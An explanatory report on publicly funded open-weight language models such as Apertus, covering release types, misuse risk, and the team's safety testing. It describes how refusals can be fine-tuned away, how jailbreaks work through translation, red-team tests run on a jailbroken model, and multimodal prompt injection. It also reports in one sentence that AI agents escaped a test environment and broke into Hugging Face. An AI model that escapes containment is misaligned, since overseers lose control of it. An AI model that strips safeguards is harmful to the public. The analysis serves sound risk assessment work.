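# Openly released public AI models and the diffusion of dangerous capabilities

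## What public AI projects release and why misuse is a concern

Public AI means artificial intelligence models and infrastructure, open to everyone, that public bodies fund or run, or that an organisation governs for public benefit. Its best-known products are large language models, the programs behind chatbots and machine translation. Switzerland's federal universities have released one called Apertus. Portugal followed in July 2026 with Amalia, which a consortium of universities and research institutions developed with €5.5 million of EU recovery money, according to CNA's *Portugal launches first open-source AI model, joining Europe's sovereignty push*. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025), a white paper from Vanderbilt University, covers the efforts of nine governments, including those of India, Japan, China and the United States.

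Most of these projects let anyone download the finished model. With commercial services such as ChatGPT, the company keeps the model on its own computers and users send it questions over the internet. A hospital or newsroom can run a downloaded model on its own machines and adapt it to its needs, but so can an attacker. How much that matters depends on what the model can do and what the attacker could already get elsewhere, a comparison researchers call marginal risk.

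### Weights, pretraining and post-training

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple processing units connected in layers. Each connection has a strength, stored as a number called a weight. During training, the network produces an output for an example, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After enough examples, the weights hold what the model has learned. Researchers also call weights parameters and measure a model's size by how many it has.

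The weights are a set of files. OpenEuroLLM, a European project, lists 9.09 billion parameters and 18.19 gigabytes for Prelude, an experimental model that was still in training in July 2026. Files of that size fit on an ordinary memory stick. At the same two bytes per parameter, the larger version of Apertus, with 70 billion parameters, would take up about 140 gigabytes. A model of that size needs servers or rented cloud machines to run, but it can be copied with only a disk and some time.

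Training has two main stages. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes both in detail. In pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet. For the largest models this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The Swiss team trained the first Apertus on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge and can continue a text plausibly but does not yet behave like an assistant.

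Post-training makes the base model more useful. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers, then reward outputs that human raters prefer. They also train it to refuse harmful requests. Most of a model's knowledge of chemistry or software comes from pretraining, while refusal training is a later, smaller adjustment to the same numbers. This matters for misuse because someone else can adjust those numbers again.

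Some publicly released models were never trained to refuse harmful requests. OpenEuroLLM publishes Prelude's checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from successive points in training, so that researchers can study how a model learns. It states that it has applied no safety alignment or instruction tuning to them.

### Kinds of release

A developer can release some parts of a model and keep others private. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) divides a model into datasets, code and weights, each with parts of its own. The code, for example, includes the programs that prepare the data, train the model and run it after training. Three kinds of release matter most for misuse.

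| Kind of release | What outsiders receive | What the provider can still do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Use of the model on the provider's servers | Read and filter requests, close accounts, change or withdraw the model | Claude, GPT-5 |
| Open-weight | The weights | Publish a new version, ask websites to delete copies | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Fully open | The weights, plus the training data (or scripts to rebuild it), code and documentation | Publish a new version, ask websites to delete copies | Apertus, OLMo |

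The press and many companies use "open source" loosely for both open-weight and fully open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most models with that label are only open-weight, because their developers withhold the training code and data. The technical report *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) criticizes most leading models for the same reason and describes a fuller release: a base model, a version tuned to follow instructions, web data from pretraining, and the code for training and evaluation.

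One model can be both hosted and downloadable. On 24 July 2026, the day Apertus 1.5 came out, the nonprofit Public AI offered it as a chat service, while the same weights were available for download (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026). A host's filters apply only to people who use the model through that host. Basdevant and colleagues stress this difference between a model and a system, noting that a developer may build a chatbot with content moderation and usage logs around the weights, but the weights can be released without either.

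Open release of this kind predates the current projects. BigScience, an international research collaboration, trained the language model BLOOM on a publicly funded French supercomputer and released it in 2022. BigScience published weights, data and code, but under a licence that restricts some uses, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* places BLOOM one step below its most open category. A licence gives the developer legal grounds to object if someone breaks its terms, but it does not stop that person from running the model.

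### The main projects

The Swiss AI Initiative, which develops Apertus, is led by two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, together with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Apertus was trained on the centre's Alps supercomputer. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the public contribution consisted of more than 10 million hours of processor time on Alps and money from the board that oversees both universities. The initiative released the first version in September 2025, in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Its partner Swisscom (2025) gives the licence as Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use.

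OpenEuroLLM is a consortium of 20 universities, companies and computing centres that has a budget of €37.4 million and promises fully open data, code and weights (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, *OpenEuroLLM*). Charles University in Prague coordinates the work. In its first year, the consortium released datasets and small reference models. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) announced plans for an 8-billion-parameter model followed by a larger one, though the project's coordinator, Jan Hajič, warned that it still needed more computing power for the final models.

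EuroLLM is a different project, despite its similar name. Its members include the translation company Unbabel and universities in Lisbon, Edinburgh, Paris and Amsterdam, and it uses EU research funds and supercomputers. It has already released models with 1.7, 9 and 22 billion parameters that cover all 24 official EU languages.

The Public AI Network is a coalition of researchers and advocates who press governments to invest in public AI and help those that do. It does not train models. Its sister project, the Public AI Inference Utility, is a nonprofit that hosts Apertus with funding from Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and others.

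### What a recipient of the weights can do

The provider of a hosted model sees each request and can refuse it, log it or close the account behind it, but no provider is watching when someone runs the weights privately. This privacy attracts many legitimate users. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the canton of Ticino translates sensitive government documents with an in-house copy of Apertus, and that the Basel news outlet Bajour uses another to search years of parliamentary transcripts. Hackers like open-weight models for much the same reason, since they can run them locally and configure them as they please, according to Ding and Anderson's Bloomberg article *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

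A recipient can also alter the model. Fine-tuning is a routine technique that takes far less computing power than pretraining, and AI Singapore used it to adapt Apertus and other models to the languages of Southeast Asia. An attacker can use the same technique to remove trained refusals by training the model on examples in which it answers harmful requests. An attacker can also undo the safety training directly and delete any filtering code that came with the download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that many users lack the skill or motive to do this before discussing the few who are highly motivated.

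Those few can then publish their modified copies, known as derivatives. Analysts have found numerous derivatives tuned for harmful tasks or stripped of safeguards, according to the November 2025 update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). So an attacker who cannot remove a model's refusals may be able to download a copy without them. Open weights also help people attack closed models, because they can search a similar open model for shared weaknesses, unobserved and for as long as they like.

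### Why a release cannot be undone

Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reported that by September 2026 people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Swissinfo cautions that downloads overstate the number of users, but the project's community lead knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than 100 derivatives.

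If the Swiss team discovered a serious danger in the model, Hugging Face could delete the files, which would deter many casual users. But copies would remain on private disks and other websites, and anyone who had one could upload it again. The team could not fix those copies either. It could only publish a corrected version and hope that people switched to it, whereas a company that hosts its model can fix a flaw for every user at once.

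A developer who starts with hosted access can publish the weights later, but cannot take them back once they are published. Testing before release therefore matters more for open weights, and it has to cover versions an attacker might retrain as well as the released version. It also has to allow for later advances, since outsiders can combine old weights with training methods and software tools that did not exist at release.

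### Dangerous capabilities and proliferation

Here, a dangerous capability means an ability that could materially help someone cause severe harm, mainly with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. This definition excludes much real misuse, such as fraud and fake intimate images, which is better documented but smaller in scale per incident.

In biology and chemistry, the evidence consists largely of risks that developers could not rule out. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. It remains hard to assess how much the need for materials still holds novices back. In computer security, there are cases of actual misuse. Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike, who reported in the autumn of 2026 that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations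 in 14 countries. This establishes that the hackers used the model, but not that the attacks would have failed without it, because the hackers may simply have preferred it to another tool.

Proliferation is the spread of dangerous capabilities to people who did not have them, so download counts measure it badly. An experienced virologist may gain nothing dangerous from downloading a model that is strong in virology, while a novice who gets reliable laboratory guidance from it may gain a lot, unless the same guidance was already easy to find online. Dangerous capabilities can also spread without open release. Thieves could steal the weights of a closed model, although no confirmed case was public by December 2025. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger one's answers, to copy abilities even from models whose weights stay private.

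People in the industry disagree about how to weigh the risks and benefits of open models. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, has said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation replies in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* that closed models have vulnerabilities too, and that people can fix the flaws they can see. The same article includes an example that supports openness. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it could not access sufficiently capable frontier ones, according to Philip Rathle of the software company Neo4j.

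Some of the largest publishers of open weights have nonetheless become more cautious. Tencent reduced the offensive cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship. According to the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, DeepSeek announced in December 2026 that it might withhold the weights of a model at or beyond the frontier in a risk area unless its own analysis documented a margin of safety. All three are commercial companies, and these decisions concern their most capable models.

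### Today's public models and a public model at the frontier

Most public AI projects do not claim to be in that range. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the Apertus project, describes it as "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". For Apertus, EuroLLM and the OpenEuroLLM models, the question is whether an attacker could use them to do anything that was not already possible with the openly available Llama, Qwen or DeepSeek models.

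A public model that matched the best commercial systems would have to be compared with hosted models and their safeguards, because nobody could yet download an equally capable model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones, so such a release might give attackers access sooner than they would otherwise have had it. Evidence about the risks of Apertus would therefore not settle the risks of a frontier model, or vice versa.

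No public model of that kind exists, but in June 2026 the European Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model in all 24 EU languages, according to its press release *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). The competition called for a model with more than 400 billion parameters. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the model would show Europe "can match the best", as quoted by Pala (2026) in *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*. A model that size would be among the largest that anyone can download, though Euronext cautions in its report on Domyn's plans that size alone does not determine performance.

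## Why publicly funded projects publish their weights

Most public AI projects publish the weights of their language models, rather than reserving the models for government agencies or offering them to the public only through a website. Their backers want taxpayers to get something for their money, countries to depend less on foreign companies, outsiders to be able to check the model, and small firms and speakers of small languages to be able to adapt it. Some funders also require publication. Only some of these aims require weights that anyone can download, and a model that a public body controls and the public can use would be enough for the rest.

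### Public return on public money

*Public AI: Infrastructure for the Common Good* (Public AI Network, 2024) argues that governments often pay for basic research, private firms turn it into products, and the public then pays those firms for access without getting a share of the profits. Publishing the weights avoids this by letting taxpayers use what they financed, but a publicly run chat service would avoid it too. The Network defines public access as use "for free or at-cost", and its examples for a public AI utility to follow include two service providers, the BBC and the US Postal Service.

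The white paper also gives a more practical reason. Running a model costs money for as long as people use it, because every answer takes processor time. The paper cites a talk about Sweden's GPT-SW3 and argues that builders without public computing power for running their models "must release their work as open source" if the public is to use it at all. These builders remain dependent on outside funding, while the companies that host their models profit. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) also reports that researchers can sometimes get funding to train a model but much less to run one. Open release is therefore partly a way to cope with a small budget, because users then pay the running costs.

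### Independence from foreign suppliers

A company that hosts a model can raise its prices, change its terms or end the service. Tan and colleagues argue that relying on a company's open-weight models carries a similar risk. Meta's Llama licence can be revoked, and Meta could stop publishing new models at any time. When Charles University announced OpenEuroLLM, it linked the project to Europe's competitiveness and "digital sovereignty", the ability to run important technology without depending on foreign suppliers.

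A state that holds the weights and owns machines to run them on can have that independence without giving the weights to anyone else. Sitaraman and Pascal make the argument for the United States in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, 2024). They cite Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine as a case in which one person could undercut government policy. They want the government to have its own data centres, models and technical staff, and think this would help even if the public option were "limited to public uses, and not commercially available".

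Open release extends the same independence to people who could never build a model themselves, such as those running a hospital or governing a poorer country. The Public AI Network notes that for every country that can invest in its own AI, many more cannot. Nobody can recall published weights, so these users do not have to trust a later government in the publishing country to keep the service open.

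Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public AI*, go further and say that following open-source standards should matter more than a model's country of origin. But a model's place on their scale of "publicness" also depends on who owns the computers. They put Spain's Alia, which the Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained on its own machine, above the American model OLMo, whose nonprofit developer published everything but trained the model on Google's infrastructure.

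### Outside audit

Sieker and colleagues argue that fully open models let outsiders reproduce the training and audit the result independently. This matters more when a public body uses the model in law, education or health care, where people may have a right to know how a system works. Their argument favors fully open models over open-weight ones. In their view, releasing weights with some documentation gives "insufficient transparency" because auditors still cannot see the training data.

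But auditors can inspect a model without its weights being public. A builder could give regulators and university researchers access under contract. Tan and colleagues mention the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American service that lets researchers examine and alter the internal workings of models on shared machines. It hosts open-weight models, but a builder could use a similar arrangement for unpublished ones. The drawback is that the builder would choose who tests the model. If the weights are public, anyone can test it without asking, including a hostile journalist or a sceptical researcher.

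### Small languages and small firms

Companies have little commercial reason to serve small languages well. According to Tan and colleagues, GPT-SW3 began as a response to ChatGPT's poor performance in Swedish and other Nordic languages. Sieker and colleagues also cite Singapore's SEA-LION, which covers 11 languages, including Khmer and Lao, and Alia, which covers Spanish and four of Spain's co-official languages. No single builder can anticipate every dialect, profession or local need, so these projects publish weights that others can fine-tune. Small firms also benefit, because they can adapt a finished model but cannot afford to pretrain one.

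Downloadable weights are hardest to replace when the aim is to let others adapt the model. A public host could offer fine-tuning as a service, but customers would have to send it their data, which a hospital or ministry may not be allowed to do. They could also make only the changes the host permitted. The freedom to change the model also lets attackers train away its refusals, so a builder cannot fully grant that freedom to legitimate users while denying it to attackers.

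### Conditions on grants and supercomputer time

Sometimes a developer has little choice about publishing the weights because the funding is for an open-source model. On 29 February 2024 the European Commission opened a call for proposals titled *Making available a high performing open-source European foundation model for fine-tuning* under Digital Europe, an EU funding programme. According to the funding database EuroAccess, the budget was €25 million, all of which could go to one project.

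The wording, as reproduced by ERRIN, a network of European regions, requires open weights. The project is to scale up an existing European model and "will release it under an open licence". The Commission adds that, unlike with existing open-source models, all relevant components will be available, and it lists anonymised training datasets, algorithms and model weights. "Relevant" leaves some room for dispute about components not listed. The stated purpose is to help European industry, especially small and medium-sized companies that want to fine-tune the model.

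This commitment was made before the model existed, so its capabilities could not yet be tested. If tests later revealed a serious danger, a builder might have to renegotiate its grant to withhold the weights.

The requirement comes from that call and does not apply to every EU grant. A second Digital Europe call from 2024, *Alliance for Language Technologies*, asked for a repository of models "for public and industrial reuse in the EU", according to the funding site Up2Europe. A repository open only to registered European users could fit that wording. The call also asked applicants who widen access to language data to consider privacy, security and "potential risks of disinformation".

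Sieker and colleagues recommend "conditional computing", in which governments attach conditions to public investment in computing wherever possible and favour projects that serve public goals such as openness. They describe public computing centres, including the EU's AI Factories, as having "unclear public attributes" unless access comes with specific conditions. This suggests that when they published, in May 2025, openness was not yet a general condition for using public supercomputers.

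### What the advocacy documents ask for

Advocates of public AI agree that governments should invest, but they differ on how much open weights matter. The Public AI Network wants governments to fund shared computing power, data and models, to set up utilities that serve consumers directly, and to build systems for needs the market neglects, such as free medical advice. It judges a project by whether the public can use it, whether the public has ultimate control over it, and whether it will last. Open weights can help with access and durability, but the Network warns that widening access "is not always as simple as making code open source". It also suggests that providers could charge usage fees, or different prices for different levels of capability, both of which depend on a host that controls access.

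Sieker and colleagues, who wrote for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung with support from the think tank Open Future, go further and ask builders to publish weights, architectures and documentation under open-source licences that let anyone use, study, modify and redistribute them. They accept access restrictions on some datasets, for instance to protect personal data, but want the weights to be universally accessible.

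Sieker and colleagues' main demand is for at least one fully open model with capabilities "approaching those of proprietary state-of-the-art systems". They call it a capstone model because developers of smaller public models could build on it, and they want permanent funding to train and run it. They also say that governments should not compete to build the largest and most capable models, which they consider unrealistic without far more public computing power. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a public model would have to keep improving to stay close to proprietary systems, and Sieker and colleagues themselves warn that it could quickly become obsolete.

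Tan and colleagues call weights "inert" on their own, because someone still has to supply processors, further training, software and an interface. They therefore want public funding for running and improving models, access for everyone, hosting by publicly accountable institutions, and commitments from private companies on openness and safety.

Openness alone does not bring users, and even a fully open model can remain obscure. In late May 2025, Llama 3.1-8B had 6 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face, while the nonprofit model Pythia had 900,000 and OLMo 2-7B had only 29,000. Meta's fame probably explains much of that gap.

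These documents agree, but they are not fully independent of each other. Joshua Tan works at the Public AI Network and helped write its white paper. Brandon Jackson, who also contributed to the white paper, reviewed the paper by Sieker and colleagues.

### The Public AI Inference Utility

The Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit, hosts Apertus, and visitors need no hardware or technical skill to use it. This is a working example of the access Tan and colleagues have in mind, and they list nonprofits among the possible hosts for public models, alongside governments, national laboratories and universities. But the Utility relies at least partly on private donors, so it is not yet the publicly funded service they propose.

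Hosting of this kind makes a public model available to many more people and lets the host filter requests and block abusive accounts. Anyone can avoid those controls, however, by downloading the same Apertus weights. Hosting could be a real barrier to misuse if the weights stayed private, but Tan and colleagues present it as an addition to open release.

They also hope that shared hosting would gather users' queries in one place, where developers could learn from them. A host that kept the queries could also search them for signs of abuse, but this would reduce the privacy that draws many people to open models.

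### What the documents say about misuse

The Public AI Network discusses misuse only as misinformation and disinformation. It suggests that public systems might have guardrails to limit tasks likely to feed disinformation campaigns. It does not discuss biological, chemical or cyber weapons, or what happens when users can download a model and remove its guardrails.

Tan and colleagues answer five objections to public AI: that the market already provides access, that open source will catch up without help, that commercial hosting is good enough, that regulation would work better, and that public bodies would be inefficient or captured by private interests. They do not include misuse among these objections, and they mention safety only in passing.

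Tan and colleagues' point about inert weights is relevant to the spread of dangerous capabilities, because if few people have the equipment and skill to run a model, few attackers can run it either. But this protection is weak for small models, and they acknowledge that people can run more and more models on consumer hardware. It also does least to stop well-funded attackers, who can rent the machines they need.

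Sieker and colleagues write in their introduction that early discussions of open models focused mainly on safety, and that support for such models has since grown. Growing support does not show that the risks are small. The paper recommends public funding for safety research and open testing tools, such as Inspect from the UK AI Safety Institute and Compl-AI from ETH Zurich. Such tools can help developers find out what a model can do, but developers still have to decide which results would be bad enough to stop a release.

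Saying little about weapons may be reasonable for small language-specific models, given what attackers can already download, but it is much harder to justify for a capstone model near the frontier.

Sitaraman and Pascal expressly leave aside whether open or closed models are better for national security, but they say more about catastrophic risk than the other advocates do and use it to argue for public ownership. They argue that AI safety is a public good in which companies invest too little, so the government needs its own frontier models to study. If a future system proved extremely dangerous, they would want public employees to encounter it first, probably in a "closed, classified facility", because governments have long experience of guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples. A government could follow this advice for its most capable models and still publish smaller ones for translators,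 hospitals and local firms.

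## How Apertus was tested and released

Most of what outsiders know about the safety testing of Apertus comes from its developers, who wrote one technical report for the first release in September 2025 and another for version 1.5 in July 2026. Both reports start from the problem that anyone who downloads a model can retrain it, so the team had to find out what Apertus could do for an attacker once its refusals were gone.

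### What the team published in September 2025

*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists four finished models. People could download a base model and a post-trained version, called Instruct, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. An attacker who wanted an Apertus without refusals could train the base model to follow instructions using different examples. The team also published its code for this kind of training.

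Swiss AI also released checkpoints from the training run along with the final weights, and scripts that let outsiders rebuild the training data, according to the model card (the page that describes a model to people who download it) for *Apertus-70B-2509*. The team added code for pretraining and evaluation, recipes for fine-tuning, and several datasets, including Romansh training examples and a set of questions about Switzerland. The models are released under the Apache 2.0 licence.

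The technical report also contains an 11-article charter on how the model should behave and a recommended system prompt, which is an instruction that a chatbot's operator places before every conversation. Both require the model to refuse requests that involve violence or illegal activity, but someone who runs the weights privately can leave the system prompt out.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues treated this first release as a demonstration of what the model could do and advised that it "should only be deployed after extensive use-case alignment and additional testing". This is sensible advice for a hospital or a bank building a service on Apertus, but it would not stop someone who wants to use the model for an attack.

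### Why the team looked to the training data for protection

In Section 5.5 of the technical report, the team reasoned that recipients can reverse any safety training, so it could not rely on refusals to keep people from dangerous information the model had learned in pretraining. Protection had to come from limiting what the model learned, and for this the team pointed to the filters it had applied to its data before training.

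The three filters removed personal information, toxic text, and pages from websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. None of them targeted hazardous chemistry or biology. A virology paper could pass through all three if it was on a site that allows AI crawling and contained no personal information or toxic language. The opt-out filter may have removed some hazardous material by accident, where a publisher had blocked AI crawlers. The team does not report using a separate filter for weapons-related text.

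The team also trained Apertus with the Goldfish objective, which leaves some words of each passage out of the training signal so that the model is never trained to reproduce the whole passage. In tests with books from Project Gutenberg, the models did no better at continuing texts that had appeared up to 128 times in their training data than texts that had not appeared at all, apart from a few classics such as the Bible that also appear widely on the web. This protects copyright and privacy, but it probably does little to limit weapons knowledge, because a model can explain a procedure without being able to reproduce the page it came from.

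The Apertus team writes that an open model must rely on an "inability to generate harmful answers" that comes from its training data, but nothing the team did to the data was designed to produce that inability. Only a test could show whether Apertus had it.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues did not try to make Apertus resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer something it would normally refuse, because stricter safety training tends to make a model less useful and an attacker can remove it anyway. They left this protection to whoever deploys the model, who can put filters around it.

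That division of labour works when there is a deployer, but an attacker with a private copy has none. The team does not discuss people who would paste a jailbreak from an internet forum into a hosted chatbot but would never download the weights and alter them. Stronger refusals would stop some of these people, who can already use Apertus through chat services run by organisations such as Public AI.

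Apertus was trained on 1,811 languages, which made safety work harder. Researchers have done most safety work in English, and translating a harmful request into a less common language is a known jailbreak. The team ran LinguaSafe, a safety test that covers only 12 languages. On requests about crime, the 70-billion-parameter model scored from 38.1 in Vietnamese to 44.0 in Korean, with English at 39.1 (lower is better). The model was about equally permissive in all 12, which is mildly reassuring about translation as a jailbreak, at least among those languages.

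Automatic graders have the same weakness. OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag a threatening dialogue the team gave it in Portuguese, but the English translation scored 0.90 higher for violence. A developer who tests in many languages and grades the answers automatically may therefore miss harmful ones. This was a good reason to have people read the answers, as the team did for its weapons tests.

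### What the HarmBench results measure

The team's main published safety comparison uses HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybercrime, other illegal acts, general harm, harassment, misinformation and copyright violations. The score is the percentage of attempts in which the model complied, so lower is better. Some prompts contain only the request, while others add a human-written jailbreak, which Hernández-Cano and colleagues call the most basic kind.

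| Model | All prompts | Direct requests | Human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B-Instruct | 31.9 | 10.3 | 36.2 |
| Apertus-8B-Instruct | 35.2 | 16.2 | 39.0 |
| EuroLLM-22B-Instruct (preview) | 8.0 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-32B-Instruct | 22.5 | 9.7 | 25.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 51.1 | 50.6 | 51.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 38.8 | 24.7 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 10.6 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
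| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4 | 29.1 | 53.5 |

Apertus-70B, the larger model, had an overall score of 31.9, worse than eight of the 11 fully open models from other developers that the team tested but better than Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. It complied with about one direct request in ten, much like OLMo 2 and less often than Llama, but with more than a third of jailbreak prompts. The overall figures match an average in which jailbreaks count five times as much as direct requests, so the score mostly reflects the kind of attack that the team had decided not to defend against.

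EuroLLM did only slightly worse under jailbreaks, going from 5.3 to 8.5. So a publicly funded project can train a model to resist simple jailbreaks. The scores do not show whether this made EuroLLM refuse more harmless questions.

The HarmBench scores in this table measure how willing the models are to comply with harmful requests, not how dangerous they are, because nobody checks whether the resulting instructions would work. SmolLM3 has the worst score and complies with about half of the requests, but it is the smallest of these models, with only 3 billion parameters, and its score doesn't mean it knows much about chemical weapons. Qwen2.5-72B looks safe at 10.6, yet an attacker who removes its refusals gets everything it knows. The scores are useful for choosing a model for a public chatbot, but they hardly matter for an attacker who has the weights.

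None of the team's other published benchmarks measures hazardous knowledge either. LinguaSafe also tests how a model handles harmful prompts. BBQ tests for social bias, ToxiGen tests whether a model can recognise veiled hate speech, and RealToxicityPrompts tests whether it produces abusive language without being asked to.

### The tests of weapons and military knowledge

The team manually tested the two Instruct models, as described in Appendix M of the technical report. The testers imagined a "moderately sophisticated" attacker seeking information about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Refusals would not remain effective after an open release, so the testers first jailbroke Apertus to see what information it could provide without them.

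The testers then asked Apertus for instructions for making weapons at home. It produced fragments that mentioned worrying ingredients and would have sounded credible to the general public, but none was complete and specific enough to be more useful than other sources a person could quickly find. The testers also gave the model instructions that experts already know to be dangerous and asked it to predict the outcome. In every language they tried, Apertus failed to recognise that any of the instructions might produce a weapon and gave only generic safety warnings.

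Apertus's failure to recognise dangerous instructions is reassuring in one respect. The internet is full of recipes that do not work, and Apertus apparently could not help a novice identify the ones that do. But the same failure would make it a poor filter for dangerous requests.

The testers took the same approach to military tactics that someone might look up during combat. Apertus had fairly detailed general military knowledge compared with other open-weight models, but it gave no tactics that the team considered detailed enough to be useful. The team judged both risks "sufficiently mitigated".

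The manual tests also covered false claims about private individuals, disinformation in small languages, and medical misinformation. The team was satisfied with the results for the first two. Medical misinformation was the weakest area. Apertus mostly declined to confirm dangerous health beliefs, but less reliably in less common languages. The team decided that this called for more systematic work later but was no reason to hold the model back, partly because other open-weight models did significantly worse. Overall, Hernández-Cano and colleagues found room for improvement but no problem that justified a delay. They also set up a public page where users can report harmful outputs.

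### How much the weapons test can establish

The test's basic idea was right. The team removed the model's refusals before testing, which a HarmBench score does not account for, and compared the model's answers with what people could already find. That comparison is central to assessing marginal risk. Many developers who publish weights could copy both steps at little cost.

The execution of the weapons test is much harder to judge, because the report describes it in only two paragraphs. They do not give the number of questions or testers, the testers' expertise, the languages, the scoring rules or the time spent. They also do not name the "rapidly accessible sources" used as the baseline. The report prints six sample prompts from the manual tests, but these concern health myths and private individuals. Keeping the weapons prompts secret makes sense, but publishing the number of prompts and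 the grading method would not have helped an attacker.

The testing apparently had no control group either. In a controlled test, some participants would use only the internet and others the internet plus Apertus, and the researchers would compare how far each group got. The Swiss testers instead read the model's answers and judged whether the answers were more useful than other sources. Experts can judge this reasonably well for a complete recipe, but they are less able to estimate how much a beginner would gain from an assistant that answers follow-up questions.

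Another, easier improvement would have been to ask Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 the same weapons questions, since the team already had both models set up for its benchmarks. If their answers had been as good or better, that would have been direct evidence that Apertus added nothing for an attacker who could already download them. Appendix M contains no such comparison for weapons.

The choice of household weapons also limits what the result shows. Crude recipes for them are easy to find, so a model can add little to what a search engine provides. A model might help more with difficult laboratory work, where a novice gets stuck on problems that no web page describes, but the team does not report testing that. The five subjects of the manual tests did not include offensive hacking.

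Finally, the testers may have missed some of the model's knowledge, as any set of questions can. The report does not specify how they jailbroke the model. It also does not mention whether they trained it further on specialist texts, as a determined attacker might.

The test is decent evidence that a person without expertise could not get a complete, working recipe for a household weapon out of the first Apertus just by asking. It provides very little evidence about advanced biology or cyberattacks. Peer review probably did not change this assessment much. The main conference in computational linguistics published the work in July 2026, but the abstract is about data, languages and memorisation and does not mention the weapons tests.

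### The use policy and the download form

People who wanted the first Apertus Instruct model had to fill in a form on Hugging Face and accept an Acceptable Use Policy dated 1 September 2025. The policy, from EPFL and ETH Zurich, does not ban any use of the model, including for weapons, hacking or fraud.

Under the policy, users also agree to indemnify the two universities against third-party claims over what they did with Apertus, and they accept legal responsibility for any personal data they process with the model. The universities promise to publish a file that users can apply as an output filter to remove information about people who have asked for its removal, and they strongly advise users to download it every six months. According to the model card, no such filter exists yet.

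The policy protects the universities from lawsuits and gives some help to people whose data is in the training set. A ban on weapons use would at least have given the universities a contractual reason to object to a derivative tuned for harmful tasks, and perhaps to ask a website to delete it. Without a ban, they depend on criminal law and the website's own rules.

The form asked for a name, a country and an affiliation, recorded the location of the user's IP address, and ended with a checkbox. It did not require proof of any of these details. Such a form keeps a record of honest users and might deter a few nervous ones, but an attacker could enter a false name.

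### What changed in Apertus 1.5

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the supercomputing centre released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. According to the technical report from EPFL and its partners, the team continued pretraining the 2025 models, the smaller on a further 4 trillion tokens and the larger on a further 2 trillion. The new models accept images and audio as well as text, but still answer only in text. They can handle 262,144 tokens at a time, four times as many as before.

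Two other changes matter more for misuse. Users can now switch on a thinking mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before it answers. This raised the smaller model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points. Apertus also became better at using tools, meaning other programs such as a search engine. On a standard test of this, the larger model rose from 58.0 to 70.1 per cent, close to Llama 3.3's 71.6, and the smaller one rose from 56.4 to 61.2.

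Each of these could make a model more useful to an attacker. A novice might show it a photograph of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong, and someone planning a cyberattack could connect it to hacking software. So the results of the 2025 weapons test can't be assumed to apply to version 1.5, even though the new models were developed from the old ones.

Despite these gains, Apertus 1.5 trails the best open-weight models on most image tests, and the larger version is hardly better than the smaller. According to the model card in Swiss AI's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, tools do not work in thinking mode, so users cannot yet combine the two most relevant improvements. The team attributes this to the software that serves the model, which other people could presumably fix.

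The supercomputing centre CSCS (2026) announced regular updates over the coming years "with steadily expanding capabilities". Each update will need its own tests.

### Whether the team repeated the dangerous-capability tests

The team repeated the tests and improved them in several ways. EPFL and its partners describe a manual review of every release candidate, which can block the release. They write that a single risk can be enough to stop a model if it is both likely and severe. In 2025, they had reported only that they found no reason to delay the release.

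The review now covers nine areas, including weapons of the same five types as before, military and insurgent use, child sexual abuse, information operations and harmful health advice. It has added offensive cybersecurity, which was one of the clearest gaps in the 2025 tests, and multimodal prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a medium such as an image.

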